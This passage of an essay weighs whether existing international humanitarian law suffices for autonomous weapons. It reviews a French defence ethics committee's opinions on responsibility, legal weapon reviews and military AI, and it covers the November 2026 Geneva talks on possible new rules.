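The committee's other reasons had little to do with IHL. It thought these weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces, and offend the dignity and ethics of French soldiers. Someone who thinks IHL is enough can accept these reasons, because they concern what kind of army France wants. Still, if general rules reliably kept such weapons out of use, there would be less reason for a separate refusal. The refusal also required France to give up little, since it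 covers machines nobody has and still allows research.

The opinion gives Pomès less support on punishment. It takes the example of the Phalanx, a gun system that defends American warships and can detect, classify and fire at incoming targets without human intervention. If it destroyed an aircraft that was not hostile, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that environment, whether they knew it could make such an error and whether the designers had documented the risk. The committee expects this to be more complex than with a weapon that needs a human decision to fire. It therefore asks the armed forces to define formally who is responsible for what, from design to use. They can do that without a treaty, but the advice would be unnecessary if the existing rules already made responsibility clear.

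The committee returned to the subject in 2025 with the French Ministry of Defence's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, which covers many uses besides weapons, including pilot training and identifying spare parts. Its fourth principle places AI used in military operations under the same legal framework as all other activities of the armed forces, which consists of French law and, in armed conflict, IHL. The committee approves of the exclusion of military systems from the European Union's AI Act, a general regulation of 2024. Of the official texts discussed here, the Opinion is the closest to Pomès's thesis.

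It also suggests that AI can improve compliance by helping to tell combatants from non-combatants and by matching a weapon's effects to the threat. Here the committee relies on a 2019 ministry task force report and gives no test results. One of its own examples, DeMAIA, supports lookouts on armoured vehicles by detecting equipment or people up to three kilometres away and marking them with a red rectangle on the crew's screen. This helps with precautions because the crew sees more, but the crew still has to decide whether a detected person is a fighter.

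The committee is less persuasive when it argues that a treaty could not prohibit AI as an unlawful weapon because AI is not a weapon in itself. The premise is fair, but lasers are not weapons in themselves either, and states still banned those designed to blind. The committee does accept that some military uses of AI may have effects that nobody can limit, and that the law of armed conflict already prohibits those uses.

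Most of its practical advice concerns legal review. France checks a weapon against international law at each stage of its life, and again when changes to the weapon or its use could undermine the earlier finding. The committee wants a full review whenever a system incorporates AI, particularly to identify or classify targets or to open fire, with methods suited to the new risks. This is a sensible way to make general rules effective before an attack. It works less well for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, since its behaviour can change between reviews. In 2021 the committee had asked for clear conditions on such learning. States also seldom publish their reviews, so a careful French procedure gives little assurance about other states' weapons.

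### Geneva, November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and states left open whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). The convention's 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

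Press reports differed on how much progress this represented. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presented it as a step towards an agreement, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described efforts to set rules as stalled. Both descriptions fit, because states agreed to work on the content but postponed deciding its legal force.

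The decision suggests that many governments see a need for rules beyond the existing ones. Most states arrived in favour of a binding agreement, as The New Indian Express notes, but countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. The decision is weaker evidence that IHL is inadequate, since governments can also want a treaty because they lack these weapons and would like their rivals to lack them too.

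Politics also influences governments that call existing law adequate, so if a political motive counts against people who call the law obsolete, it counts against those governments too. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and at earlier sessions it had maintained that existing IHL was sufficient. A state that wants to keep its options open has an interest in taking that position. This does not make the position wrong, and nothing suggests that Pomès held it for such a reason.

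The content of the text will matter more for Pomès's thesis than the fact that states are writing one. Guidance on how to apply distinction, proportionality and precautions to autonomous weapons would be consistent with the idea that existing law can adapt. A binding ban on a class of weapons would be much harder to reconcile with his 2015 chapter.
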